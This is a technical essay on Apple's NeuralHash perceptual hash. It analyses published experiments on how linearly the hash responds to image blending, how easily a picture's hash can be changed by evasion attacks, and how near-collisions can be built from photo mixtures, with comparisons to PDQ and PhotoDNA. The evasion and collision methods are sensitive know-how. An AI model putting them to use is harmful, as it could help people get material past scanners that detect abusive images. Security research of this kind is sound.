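The pictures came from ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. As in the toy fade, each pixel of a blend is a weighted average, with weight a for the first picture, x1, and 1 − a for the second, x2. Partway through, the blend looks like a double exposure. Bhatia and Meng hashed blends at values of a from 0 to 1, then measured how similar each hash was to the hashes of the two originals and the neighbouring blend.

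With an ideal hash, the similarity to x1 would stay near 0.5 as a rises until the blend looks like x1, and then jump to 1. Bhatia and Meng produced such curves by applying SHA-256 to NeuralHash's output. Similarity to the originals then stayed around 0.5 except near the ends of the fade, and similarity between neighbouring blends switched between 1 and about 0.5.

With NeuralHash alone, by contrast, the similarity to x1 climbs from about 0.5 to 1 at a nearly steady rate as a rises, while the similarity to x2 falls in the same way. A straight line from 0.5 to 1 passes through 0.75 at the halfway point, which means agreement in 72 of the 96 positions. Two unrelated hashes would agree in 48 positions on average, and 72 is about five standard deviations above that.

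One pair of pictures could be a fluke, so Bhatia and Meng averaged the curves over what they call a large set of randomly sampled pairs. They found the same pattern, with tight 99% confidence intervals. These intervals show how precisely the experiment estimates the average, not how much individual pairs vary. They do not state the number of pairs, but with 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.05 between them, for example, the interval would extend only 0.004 on either side of the average.

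An average can also be straighter than the curves that went into it. Suppose each pair's similarity jumped from 0.5 to 1 at a single weight, and these weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each curve would be a step, but their average would be a straight line. The curves for a single pair also slope, which rules this out for that pair, but the evidence that most individual pairs slope is weaker than it looks from the tight intervals.

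Bhatia and Meng sometimes call the behaviour approximately linear and sometimes approximately piecewise linear. The second claim is weaker, since a curve made of enough straight pieces can follow almost any shape. They do not count the pieces, fit a straight line or report how far the curves deviate from one. The curves are clear enough to rule out the ideal, but they do not measure how linear NeuralHash is.

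### Hyperplane bits measure angles

NeuralHash's last step explains part of the result. Doubling a feature vector changes no bits, just as doubling the pixels left the toy hash unchanged. The hash depends only on the vector's direction, so comparing two hashes amounts to comparing two directions.

Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, set out the exact relationship. If two vectors meet at an angle t, in radians, a random hyperplane through the origin gives them the same bit with probability

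1 − t/π.

Two vectors that point in different directions span a plane, and the hyperplane cuts this plane along a line through the origin. If the hyperplane's direction is uniformly random, so is the line's. Rotating the line through π radians covers all its possible positions, and it separates the two vectors for t of those radians, where t is the angle between them. The vectors therefore get different bits with probability t/π.

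Goemans and Williamson had used this technique to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Charikar saw that it could also produce compact summaries of data, with a computer storing a few bits for each item and later estimating the angle between two items by counting the bits that differ.

Under this formula, vectors that point the same way agree in every position. Vectors at 45 degrees agree in three quarters of the positions on average, and vectors at a right angle agree in half. With 96 bits, vectors at 45 degrees are expected to agree in 72 positions, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the estimated angle has an uncertainty of about 8 degrees.

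The formula averages over random planes, whereas NeuralHash uses one fixed set. Over many pairs of pictures, the fixed set should give about the same average as new random planes for each pair, provided Apple chose its planes without favouring any direction. Charikar's version does this by drawing the matrix entries from a normal distribution.

According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, contrastive training also usually measures the closeness of two feature vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Apple has not disclosed its training objective, but if it followed this practice, the hash is a coarse measure of the same angle that training adjusted.

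A similarity of 0.5 between unrelated pictures implies that their feature vectors are roughly at right angles, which is normal for vectors with many dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the angle between two random directions averages 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 5 degrees.

In the hyperplane step, the share of matching bits falls at a constant rate as the angle between two feature vectors grows. If the feature vector turned suddenly during a fade, many bits would flip at once. The slope in the experiment therefore also requires the network's feature vector to turn gradually.

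### The curve an exactly linear network would give

Charikar's formula can be used to predict what the experiment would show if the network were exactly linear, though neither he nor Bhatia and Meng made this calculation. Let u and v be the feature vectors of the two originals. Assume that the blend's feature vector is exactly au + (1 − a)v, and that u and v are perpendicular and equally long.

The blend's vector then extends a units in the direction of u and 1 − a units in the direction of v. The tangent of its angle to u is (1 − a)/a, so the expected similarity to the first picture is

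1 − arctan((1 − a)/a)/π.

At a = 0 the angle is 90 degrees and the similarity is 0.5. The table compares this curve with a straight line from 0.5 to 1.

| First picture's weight | Angle to its features | Similarity with linear features | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 6° | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 18° | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 45° | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 72° | 0.60 | 0.625 |
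| 0.10 | 84° | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.00 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even a perfectly linear network would give a slightly S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, twice as steep in the middle as at the ends. The curve stays within 0.023 of the line, or about two bits in 96. Random variation for a single pair of pictures is larger, with a standard deviation of about three bits at a similarity of 0.9, so a graph of one fade could not show which of the two shapes was right.

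An average over many pairs could reveal the S-shape, but unequal feature vectors would partly hide it. Suppose one picture's vector is twice as long as the other's. At equal weights, the blend's hash has an expected similarity of 0.85 to the picture with the longer vector and 0.65 to the other. In a random sample, the first picture has the longer vector about as often as the second, so the average similarity to the first picture is still 0.75 at the halfway point. When the first picture's weight is 0.75, the average is 0.88, which is closer to the straight line than the 0.90 for vectors of equal length. The average can therefore be nearly straight even if individual curves bend noticeably in opposite directions.

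The height at which the two similarity curves cross is more informative. With linear features, the blend's vector stays in the plane that contains u and v. Its angles to the two originals add up to 90 degrees, and the two similarities add up to 1.5. If the vector were 30 degrees out of that plane at the halfway point, both similarities would fall from 0.75 to about 0.71. At 60 degrees, they would fall to about 0.61, not far above chance.

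With linear features, as in the toy hash, only the bits that differ between the two originals can flip. Under the assumptions above, about half of them will have flipped by the halfway point. The order in which they flip depends on the 96 products before the step function, which cannot be read from the finished hashes. Someone with only the two originals' hashes can therefore estimate how many bits will have flipped at a given weight, but not which ones.

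### A network made of straight pieces

The hyperplane formula explains the second half of the pipeline. It is less certain why the network's features turn so steadily, but one likely reason is how such networks compute them. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through an activation function, most commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A weighted sum is linear, and a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a network built only from these parts is piecewise linear.

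*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every bend in a network's output along the line between two inputs. Its example is a tiny network that assesses loan applicants, and the line runs from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and an income of $50,000. Along this line, the first number entering the ReLU goes from −1 to 2, and the second goes from 4 to −2. After the ReLU, the first number stays at zero for a third of the way and then rises, while the second falls to zero two thirds of the way along and stays there. Between these two bends, both numbers change linearly.

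The same reasoning applies to a fade between photographs. Suppose a ReLU in the first layer receives the number p from one picture and q from the other. During the fade it receives ap + (1 − a)q, as a goes from 0 to 1. If p and q are both positive, the ReLU outputs that same blend. If both are negative, it outputs zero throughout. The output departs from a straight line only if p and q have opposite signs. With p = 1 and q = −1, for example, it is zero for the first half of the fade and then rises to 1.

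Such bends are common, so piecewise linearity does not by itself explain a nearly straight curve. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the straight pieces along lines from a black image to pictures in CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs. Their three networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces per line, more than enough to trace a complicated curve.

But the bends may largely cancel out. Sotoudeh and Thakur also estimated how much each pixel contributes to a network's output by averaging the network's gradients along the line from black to the picture. In the network with about 2,600 pieces per line, about 92 evenly spaced samples were typically enough to come within 5% of the exact value, excluding some outliers. This suggests that many of the small changes average out, but it does not show that the output changes at a constant rate.

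The argument from piecewise linearity also doesn't fully apply to NeuralHash. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* describes NeuralHash's network as a modified MobileNetV3 with 1.8 million parameters. The standard MobileNetV3 uses ReLUs in some layers and a function with a curved middle section in others, so parts of it are not piecewise linear.

### Why training might favour gradual change

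An older theory gives a reason to expect neural networks to be nearly linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it because the network is too linear. Many researchers had previously blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Their argument starts with a single weighted sum w · x. Adding a change η to the input x changes the sum by w · η. If each of the n inputs may change by at most ε, the sum grows most when every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε. This increases the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Each change may be too small to see, but the total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which for NeuralHash is 360 × 360 × 3 = 388,800.

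Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers had deliberately built them from components that behave "in very linear ways" because this makes them easier to train. They tested this on a network that classified handwritten digits. As they added more and more of one fixed pattern to a picture, the scores for the ten digits changed in conspicuously straight segments.

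They also tried units that respond strongly near a particular input and very little elsewhere. An ideal perceptual hash would need a similarly abrupt change, from one code for everything close to a picture to an unrelated code just beyond. Deep networks of these units proved hard to train, and every version nonlinear enough to resist the tiny changes made many errors on its own training data. This evidence is old and comes from small classifiers, but it offers a plausible reason why the output of a network trained by ordinary methods would change gradually.

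Training for stability may also help explain why the output is nearly linear. Apple intended NeuralHash to give altered copies of a photograph nearby feature vectors, and a network that has learned to do this cannot change its features sharply with every small change to the image. A fade from one image to another is a long series of small changes, so the features may move only a little at each step.

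Stability alone would not produce a straight line. If the training had worked perfectly, the hash would stay constant near each original and change mostly in the middle of the fade. Instead, it changes steadily almost from the start, which suggests that the network responds gradually even to small amounts of blending. Apple has not disclosed its training data, and nothing suggests that the data included blended photographs.

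Results for other edits are mixed. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* reports that the share of changed bits rose almost linearly with the amount of cropping or shrinking. Rotation also changed the hash gradually, but not in proportion to the angle. One degree changed more than 5% of the bits, while 32 degrees changed only a little over 30%.

*Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that a path of inputs shrinks slightly in expected length as it passes through a ReLU network with the standard random starting weights. Researchers had widely believed that the path would grow exponentially longer with depth. Depth alone therefore need not turn a fade between two images into a long, wandering path of outputs. But training changes the weights, and a short path can still be curved.

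### Evidence that the picture is more complicated

Sotoudeh and Thakur used their method to test the linear theory of adversarial examples, and the theory failed. In its simplest form, the theory implies that a picture and its slightly altered, misclassified copy lie on the same straight piece. But the line between them crossed many pieces, significantly more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Using the network's slope at the original picture to estimate its slope along the line also gave an average error of more than 250%.

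This is compatible with the smooth curves for NeuralHash because the two findings concern different scales. For example, the slope of the function a + 0.01 sin(500a) swings between −4 and 6, so the slope at one point is almost no help in predicting the slope slightly further along. Yet the function never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line. One bit is also about 0.01 of a 96-bit hash, so the hash is too coarse to show ripples of this size. The network's output could therefore be jagged at small scales and still change steadily across a whole fade.

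The same experiments give some support to the idea that training for stability matters. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to withstand deliberate attacks had up to five times fewer straight pieces along the same lines. They could not tell whether fewer pieces make a network more robust, robust training reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both. NeuralHash's contrastive training is a milder form of stability training, so the effect may not carry over.

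Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) lists competing explanations, including the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the network's use of patterns that help with classification but are not robust. The linear theory therefore makes NeuralHash's behaviour less surprising but does not establish its cause.

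Another difficulty is that double exposures are not ordinary photographs. According to *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016), the ghostly overlaps in a pixel blend show that it has left the manifold, the curved surface on which natural images lie. The paper draws on a hypothesis that convolutional networks flatten this manifold, so that a straight line between two feature vectors corresponds to a believable change in the picture. This idea has had some success in image editing, but it describes blends of features and does not directly explain why a blend of pixels, which leaves the manifold, should have features halfway between those of the originals.

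*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) blended the features of two pictures inside AlexNet, an early image classifier, and trained other networks to turn the results back into images. Blends from the last convolutional layer came out as a simple overlay of the two pictures. Blends from the next layer, which combines information from the whole image, came out as a smooth morph from one picture into the other. In AlexNet, then, blending features resembled blending pixels only up to a certain depth. NeuralHash takes its 128 numbers from the end of its network, where the resemblance might already have weakened.

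A line that is straight in one description of an image need not be straight in another. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) points out that a straight path through one set of numbers describing textures is likely to be curved in a second set describing the same textures, because the relationship between the two is highly nonlinear. NeuralHash's steady response to a fade is therefore a finding about this network, and researchers would have to test other neural hashes separately.

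### What blending cannot settle

The experiment followed straight lines between pairs of natural photographs, and a hash can behave steadily along those lines while reacting much more sharply in other directions. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, a gradient attack changed at least one bit of almost any hash with an average Euclidean change of only 0.72 across the whole image. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.7 at each value, on NeuralHash's scale from −1 to 1, the distance between them is roughly 440. On the curve calculated above, the first bit should flip after about 3% of the fade, or a distance of about 14, which is almost 20 times the average change the gradient attack needed.

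Even so, the change the attack had to make to the picture grew in proportion to the share of bits it had to flip. The hash may therefore change nearly in proportion to the picture under edits other than fades, at a rate that depends heavily on the direction of the edit. However, the attack did not follow a single straight line, so it is not a second test of the same property.

The finished hash also doesn't show how much of the regularity comes from the network. A hash similarity of 0.75 suggests an angle of about 45 degrees, but many different feature vectors lie at that angle to the original. The similarity also combines 96 separate bit comparisons, so the total can look smooth even if some products rise and fall unevenly during the fade and their bits may flip at scattered points or flip back.

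Reading the 128 features directly would help separate the two effects. The extracted network makes this possible, although it would leave the black-box setting that Bhatia and Meng chose. Researchers could measure how far each blend's features lie from the straight line between the originals' features, and whether they move along it at a steady rate. Repeating the fades on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the effect is present without training.

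## Evasion: changing the hash while the picture looks the same

Evasion exploits failures of neighbourhood consistency. No useful hash can have this consistency everywhere, so resistance to evasion in practice depends on how far an ordinary picture is from the nearest point where its code changes. With NeuralHash, that distance is very small.

### Why one bit flips so easily

With 96 hyperplanes, almost every picture's feature vector lies close to at least one, and under exact matching a single flipped bit prevents a match.

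Charikar's formula shows how quickly this happens. If an edit turns the feature vector by t degrees, each bit flips with probability t/180. Treating the planes as independent, all 96 bits survive with probability

(1 − t/180)⁹⁶.

The chance that the hash stays the same is 59% if the features turn by one degree, 7% for five degrees and 0.4% for ten. The features of unrelated pictures are roughly 90 degrees apart, so the hash is almost certain to change by the time the features have turned ten degrees, a ninth of the way towards another picture. NeuralHash's features respond gradually even to small amounts of blending, so blending in a little of another image can be enough to change the hash.

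Under exact matching, a longer code is easier to evade. With 256 bits, the chance that the hash stays the same after a one-degree turn falls from 59% to 24%, because there are more planes to cross.

The same geometry helps explain why gradient attacks need much smaller changes than blending does. In 128 dimensions, the nearest of 96 random planes is on average only about 0.07 degrees from the vector. Gradients let an attacker move the vector straight towards that plane. An edit that ignores the planes, such as a blend, has to turn the vector by about 1.9 degrees before one flip is expected.

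### The test on 10,000 pairs

Bhatia and Meng drew 10,000 random pairs of pictures from ImageNette and tried to change the hash of one picture in each pair by mixing in a little of the other, which worked every time. The altered pictures had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.981 to the originals, where 1 means identical. In their published example, a photograph of a petrol pump looks almost unchanged after they mixed in a picture of a cassette player, but its hash differs in several bits.

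The main finding is that the hash changed early in the fade between two unrelated pictures, while the picture still looked much the same. The evidence for this is the SSIM score. The success rate of 100% is less informative, because unrelated pictures almost always have different hashes, so any perceptual hash would have to change somewhere in the fade.

There were also some failures that the average doesn't show. Bhatia and Meng report a few outliers with an SSIM below 0.7, which they attribute to an unsuitable second picture. Their 95% confidence interval of ±0.0005 implies a standard deviation of about 0.026, so these outliers are more than ten standard deviations below the mean. Bhatia and Meng required a successful result to show the same content as the original, but set no minimum SSIM and seem to have counted the outliers as successes.

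### What SSIM measures

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images x and y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)].

Here μ is the average pixel value, σ² is the variance, which measures contrast, and σ_xy is the covariance, which measures how closely the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Programs usually compute the score in many small windows and average the results.

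If four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, adding 0.1 to each changes only their average, and the SSIM with the original is 0.98. Halving the original contrast, to 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, gives an SSIM of 0.80. Reversing the original order keeps the average and the contrast but inverts the pattern, and the SSIM is −0.98.

These results use the standard SSIM constants for pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.0001 and 0.0009. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* does too. Bhatia and Meng print the square roots of these values, 0.01 and 0.03, which may be only a misprint. If they did compute with the larger constants, their SSIM scores are too high, especially in smooth areas such as sky. For example, two faint, unrelated textures with equal brightness and a variance of 0.001 each have an SSIM of 0.31 with the standard constants and 0.94 with the larger ones.

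Even without such a slip, SSIM scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, found that public implementations differ in performance. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that SSIM can give unexpected or invalid results, even in simple cases. SSIM also penalises shifts and rotations that a viewer would hardly notice, so it cannot fairly compare blending with such edits. Bhatia and Meng did not ask people whether they could see the difference. Their score is good evidence that the pictures usually kept their structure, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice a faint trace of the second image.

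### Counting one changed bit as success

Bhatia and Meng counted any difference between the two hashes, even a single bit, as a change. This suits the system that Apple described, in which only equal hashes matched. It gives little information about a service that matches hashes within some distance of each other.

Changing one bit is also an easy test to pass. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* found that moderate JPEG compression changed about 2% of NeuralHash's bits, or roughly two out of 96, so many pictures that were merely re-saved would count as successful evasions. This is a serious weakness of exact matching, but it means the test doesn't show how well blending works against a rule that allows some bits to differ.

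If the matching rule tolerates differing bits, the attacker must cross many planes instead of one. In the linear model of NeuralHash, an equal blend of two unrelated pictures changes 24 of the 96 bits on average, so a rule that tolerated 24 differing bits would often still match the blend to the original. Simple blending would therefore usually spoil the picture before it evaded such a rule.

But the same rule would cause many false matches. Even if NeuralHash produced random codes for unrelated pictures, a list of 100,000 hashes would match about one innocent photograph in 20 at that tolerance. Real hashes would cause more false matches, because different pictures can have related codes. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) noticed that many NeuralHash codes differed in as few as 30% of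 their bits.

When a service raises its matching tolerance, false matches can increase faster than the change an attacker must make to evade detection. In a recount that excluded duplicate pictures, Jain and colleagues estimated that PDQ would wrongly flag about one million images a day on WhatsApp at a tolerance of 70 bits out of 256, and about 1.6 billion at 90. The change needed to escape a match grew only slowly as the tolerance rose.

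An attacker with access to gradients can evade the hash with even less visible change to the image. When the attack in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* had to change only one bit of the hash, the average SSIM between the original and altered images was 0.9999. When it had to change more than half the bits, the average was still 0.96. The attack succeeded on every image at every level tested. No workable threshold would have stopped it, because two random hashes differ in about half their bits. Tolerating some differing bits therefore protects mainly against ordinary edits and crude attacks.

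### An experiment with stricter limits

Madden and colleagues argued that earlier studies overstated the power of black-box attacks because they set no realistic limits. They attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 ImageNet pictures, with up to 5,000 queries per picture. An attempt succeeded only if the hash changed by more than a set share of its bits and the picture changed by less than 0.1 per pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

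Their method first pushed the hash away from the original's without regard for how the picture looked. It then used the remaining queries to reduce the visible damage while keeping the hash away from the original's. They tried three versions and three existing attacks. The table gives the best success rate among the six.

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
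| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues based their conclusions mainly on the 30% row, because most pairs of different pictures have hashes at least that far apart. But to evade detection, a picture's hash only has to change by more than the scanner tolerates. If the scanner tolerated differences in up to 10% of the bits, the same attacks would have hidden 99 of the 100 pictures from NeuralHash. Whether NeuralHash looks fairly robust or almost defenceless in this experiment therefore depends on the scanner's tolerance.

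The picture changed more visibly when more bits of the hash had to differ. In one sample picture attacked under NeuralHash, the average change per pixel was 0.02 when 10% of the bits had to differ, 0.07 at 30% and 0.19 at 40%. The changes were larger under PDQ, at 0.07 for 10% and 0.14 for 30%, which was already beyond the limit.

The paper's general conclusion, that all three hashes show notable robustness, does not fit the 92% for PhotoDNA. But that figure is hard to interpret, because PhotoDNA's hash consists of 144 numbers from 0 to 255, and Madden and colleagues counted differing bits. In ordinary binary notation, going from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits, while going from 0 to 128 changes only one. If small edits scramble the lowest three bits of every number, about 19% of all bits will differ, although no number will have changed by more than 7. A rule that compared the numbers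 themselves might still match many of the altered pictures to the originals.

Madden and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to how irregularly the hash changes. A black-box attacker makes small trial changes to a picture and uses the resulting changes in the hash to estimate which way to alter it. Very small trials often change no bits, and larger ones flip bits erratically, so the estimates are poor. Blending does not need these estimates, because it relies on the steady trend over a whole fade.

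The limit on queries is more questionable than the limit on distortion. A service that hashes pictures on its own servers could plausibly stop an attacker long before 5,000 attempts, but 5,000 is a small number with client-side scanning. Madden and colleagues acknowledge that slow software restricted how many queries they could make, so the limit partly reflects their own equipment. They also left out white-box attacks because the designs were proprietary, but that reason is less convincing now that researchers have extracted NeuralHash and reconstructed PhotoDNA.

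### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Bhatia and Meng report a 100% success rate for blending against NeuralHash, and Madden and colleagues report 28% for their attacks, but they set different requirements for success, so these rates do not show that blending is the stronger attack. Blending had to change one bit of the hash, while the other attacks had to change at least 29 and stay within a fixed limit on distortion. At the lowest requirement that Madden and colleagues report, 10% of the bits, their best attack had to change ten bits and succeeded 99% of the time.

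The same problem affects comparisons between hashes. A tolerance of 30% allows far more chance matches under NeuralHash than under PDQ, because PDQ's code is longer. Two random 96-bit NeuralHash codes fall within 30% of each other about 27 times in a million, while two random 256-bit PDQ codes do so about three times in 100 billion. A service could therefore use a tolerance for PDQ that would overwhelm it with false matches under NeuralHash. Jain and colleagues likewise warn against direct comparisons between hashes, because each needs its own thresholds.

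Comparing attacks requires knowing more than the matching rule. Jain and colleagues had a success rate of more than 99.9% with no fixed limit on distortion. When they limited changes to 0.1 per pixel, they still beat PDQ's highest threshold, about 35% of the bits, on 73% of pictures. With the same limit, Madden and colleagues beat a threshold of 30% on only 1% of pictures. The most obvious difference is that Jain and colleagues allowed up to eight million queries per picture, 1,600 times as many as Madden and colleagues.

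Results can differ even for the same hash and a similar rule. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a black-box test with a tolerance of 20% and a distortion limit of about 0.1 per pixel, and evaded undefended NeuralHash on 28% of pictures. Madden and colleagues evaded it on 77%. Sun, Kim and colleagues used a different attack with at most 1,500 queries, and the two teams may also have tested different editions of NeuralHash.

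To rank hashes fairly, an experiment would have to set each one's tolerance to produce the same rate of false matches on the same photographs, give every attacker the same access and number of queries, and measure how much visible damage it takes to evade each hash. None of these experiments did this for NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA together.

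## Near-collisions built from ordinary photographs

In a near-collision attack, someone starts with a given hash and tries to make a different-looking picture whose hash is close to it. This is much harder than evasion, which only requires moving a picture's hash away from its original value. To escape an exact match, the feature vector has to cross any one of NeuralHash's 96 planes, whereas to match a given hash it has to be on the correct side of all 96.

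### From all images to mixtures

A picture at NeuralHash's input size consists of 388,800 numbers, so there are far too many possible pictures to search through. Bhatia and Meng considered only weighted sums of a fixed set of k photographs:

I = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_k x_k.

The absolute values of the weights add up to 1. A positive weight adds a photograph to the mixture, and a negative weight adds the photograph's negative. With 250 photographs, the search is over 250 numbers instead of 388,800.

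Bhatia and Meng credit approximate linearity with making the problem tractable in this way. An attacker can restrict the search to mixtures whatever the hash, but linearity makes the restricted search worth doing. If each small change to the weights produced an unrelated hash, choosing 250 numbers would be as hopeless as choosing 388,800. With NeuralHash, a small change to the weights usually changes the hash only a little, so the attacker can tell whether it helped.

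The restriction also rules out less than it seems to, because a few hundred ordinary photographs may be enough to match a given hash. If the network were exactly linear, the mixture's feature vector would be the same weighted sum of the photographs' feature vectors. These have only 128 dimensions, so 250 sufficiently varied photographs could be combined to point in any direction, and for any given hash some mixture would match it exactly. The real network is only approximately linear, so a match is not guaranteed.

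### Why mixing two candidates helps

Bhatia and Meng searched with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate mixtures and scores each by the Hamming similarity between its hash and the target hash. Each round, it creates new candidates by blending two existing ones or slightly changing one weight. The population shrinks as the search goes on, leaving only the better candidates.

The four-pixel toy hash shows how blending two images can produce a closer match to a target hash. Suppose the target is 111. One candidate has the pixels (6, 6, 4, 2), which give the three numbers 6, 2 and −2 and the hash 110. Another has the pixels (6, 2, 4, 6), which give −2, 2 and 6 and the hash 011. Each is wrong in one bit. An equal blend has the pixels (6, 4, 4, 4), which give 2, 2 and 2 and the hash 111. Blending averages the candidates' numbers, so the −2 behind each wrong bit is outweighed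 by the other candidate's 6.

Blending can also increase the number of wrong bits. The pixels (4, 6, 6, 2) and (4, 2, 6, 6) give the hashes 110 and 011 too, but their equal blend has the hash 010, which is wrong in two bits. Here, each candidate was wrong by a large margin. An attacker who sees only the finished hashes can't see these margins, and so has to try a blend and check its score.

There is reason to expect that blending two candidates will, on average, bring the result closer to the target, because in feature space what both share with the target adds up, while their differences from it partly cancel. Suppose the candidates' feature vectors are equally long, at right angles to each other, and each 60 degrees from the target's. By Charikar's formula, each candidate's hash should agree with the target's in about 64 of 96 bits. If the network were exactly linear, an equal blend would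 be only 45 degrees from the target and should agree in about 72 bits.

This gain disappears if the candidates scored well by chance, because their correct bits then have no larger margins than their wrong ones. A blend of two such candidates with 64 correct bits each would also have about 64 on average. But the two would disagree in about 43 positions, and in each of these the blend could take either bit. About one blend in five would gain three bits or more. An algorithm that keeps only the better blends can therefore make progress even when the average blend is no improvement.

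### The search on 150 hashes

The source photographs came from ImageNette's training set, 25 from each of its ten classes. The targets were the hashes of 150 other photographs, 15 from each class. The search began with 100 mixtures and added 20 in each of 50 rounds, which makes about 1,100 candidates per target.

On average, the best mixtures' similarity to the target was about six standard deviations above 0.5, the level expected by chance. Bhatia and Meng found no exact collision.

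With a standard deviation of 0.05, six standard deviations above 0.5 is a similarity of about 0.8, so a typical mixture had about 77 of the 96 bits right and 19 wrong.

A baseline of 0.5 is too low for this comparison, though, because it is the expected similarity for a single random hash, and the search chose its result from about 1,100. The closest of 1,100 random 96-bit hashes would, on average, have a similarity to the target of about 0.67. This figure is also calculated here and does not come from Bhatia and Meng, but their definition of strong non-invertibility requires this kind of baseline. The genetic algorithm therefore improved on random search by about 13 bits, not the 29 suggested by the comparison with 0.5.

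| Result | Similarity to target | Wrong bits | Chance that one random hash is at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,100 random hashes | 0.67 | 32 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Typical mixture found by the search | 0.8 | 19 | 1 in a billion |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ |

An improvement of 13 bits is still far too large to be luck. The best of 1,100 random hashes usually has 64 correct bits, give or take two or three, and the search averaged far more than that over 150 targets. Reaching 77 correct bits by trying random hashes would take about a billion attempts.

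Real photographs might do somewhat better than random hashes, because their NeuralHash codes are not fully independent. Madden and colleagues saw many pairs that differed in as few as 30% of their bits. If the similarity between unrelated photographs had a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.05, for example, the best match among 1,100 photographs would average about 0.73. Bhatia and Meng did not test this, but when they repeated the search after passing NeuralHash's output through SHA-256, most of the advantage disappeared, so the search clearly relied on some regularity in the hash.

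The choice of source photographs probably helped too. The photographs included 25 from the same class as each target, so a search for the hash of a church could use 25 other churches. If pictures of the same kind tend to have similar hashes, this made the search easier. An attacker trying to match the hash of an illegal image using only harmless photographs would have less suitable material. Repeating the search without photographs from the target's class would show how much this matters.

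Bhatia and Meng also noticed that the mixtures often resembled the hidden target photographs in colour and shape. The algorithm had no access to those photographs and scored only the hashes, so any real resemblance must have come through the 96 bits. They judged the resemblance by eye and did not measure it.

### Nineteen bits short of a match

NeuralHash was designed so that its hashes would look random to anyone without a similar picture. The experiment shows that they do not, and that an attacker who can only read hashes can exploit this. It breaks Bhatia and Meng's strict rule against near-collisions, but not their weaker rule, which forbids finding a picture with exactly the target hash.

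Under Apple's protocol, a picture with 19 wrong bits would not match. It is also less than four fifths of the way to an exact match, even though 77 of its 96 bits are right. A random hash gets that close about once in a billion attempts, and an exact match is about 10²⁰ times rarer. Each remaining bit is also harder to correct, because a small change to a good mixture is more likely to spoil a correct bit than to fix a wrong one.

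A longer search might get closer. The published one tried only about 1,100 candidates per target, and someone with the hash function on their own device could try millions. Or the network may be too far from linear for mixtures of these 250 photographs to reach most hashes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A service that tolerated 19 differing bits would accept many of the mixtures, but it would also produce too many accidental matches. Even if unrelated pictures had perfectly random 96-bit hashes, a list of 100,000 entries would match about one innocent photograph in 11,000. At WhatsApp's 2017 volume, that is about 400,000 false matches a day. The mixtures would therefore be a practical threat mainly to a scanner that was already too lenient to use.

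The mixtures would also make poor bait, because the search selects them only by their hashes and does nothing to make them look like ordinary photographs. Bhatia and Meng considered another method, which calculates the weights from the source photographs' hashes, but found it hard to consistently produce reasonable-looking colliding pictures with it.

### Starting from a chosen picture

An attacker who wants to deceive someone needs control over what the picture shows. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues tested attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ that start with a chosen picture and alter it until its hash is close to that of a target image. The attacker needs the target's hash but not the image itself. The method estimates which direction of change will bring the hashes closer by trying small random alterations and measuring how each affects the distance between them.

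In a test on 30 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, the attack reached the matching threshold for all 30 on PDQ within about three hours and for 17 on PhotoDNA within about four. A refined version succeeded on 27 of the 30 pairs on PhotoDNA. Because the sample is small, the original attack's true success rate on PhotoDNA could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

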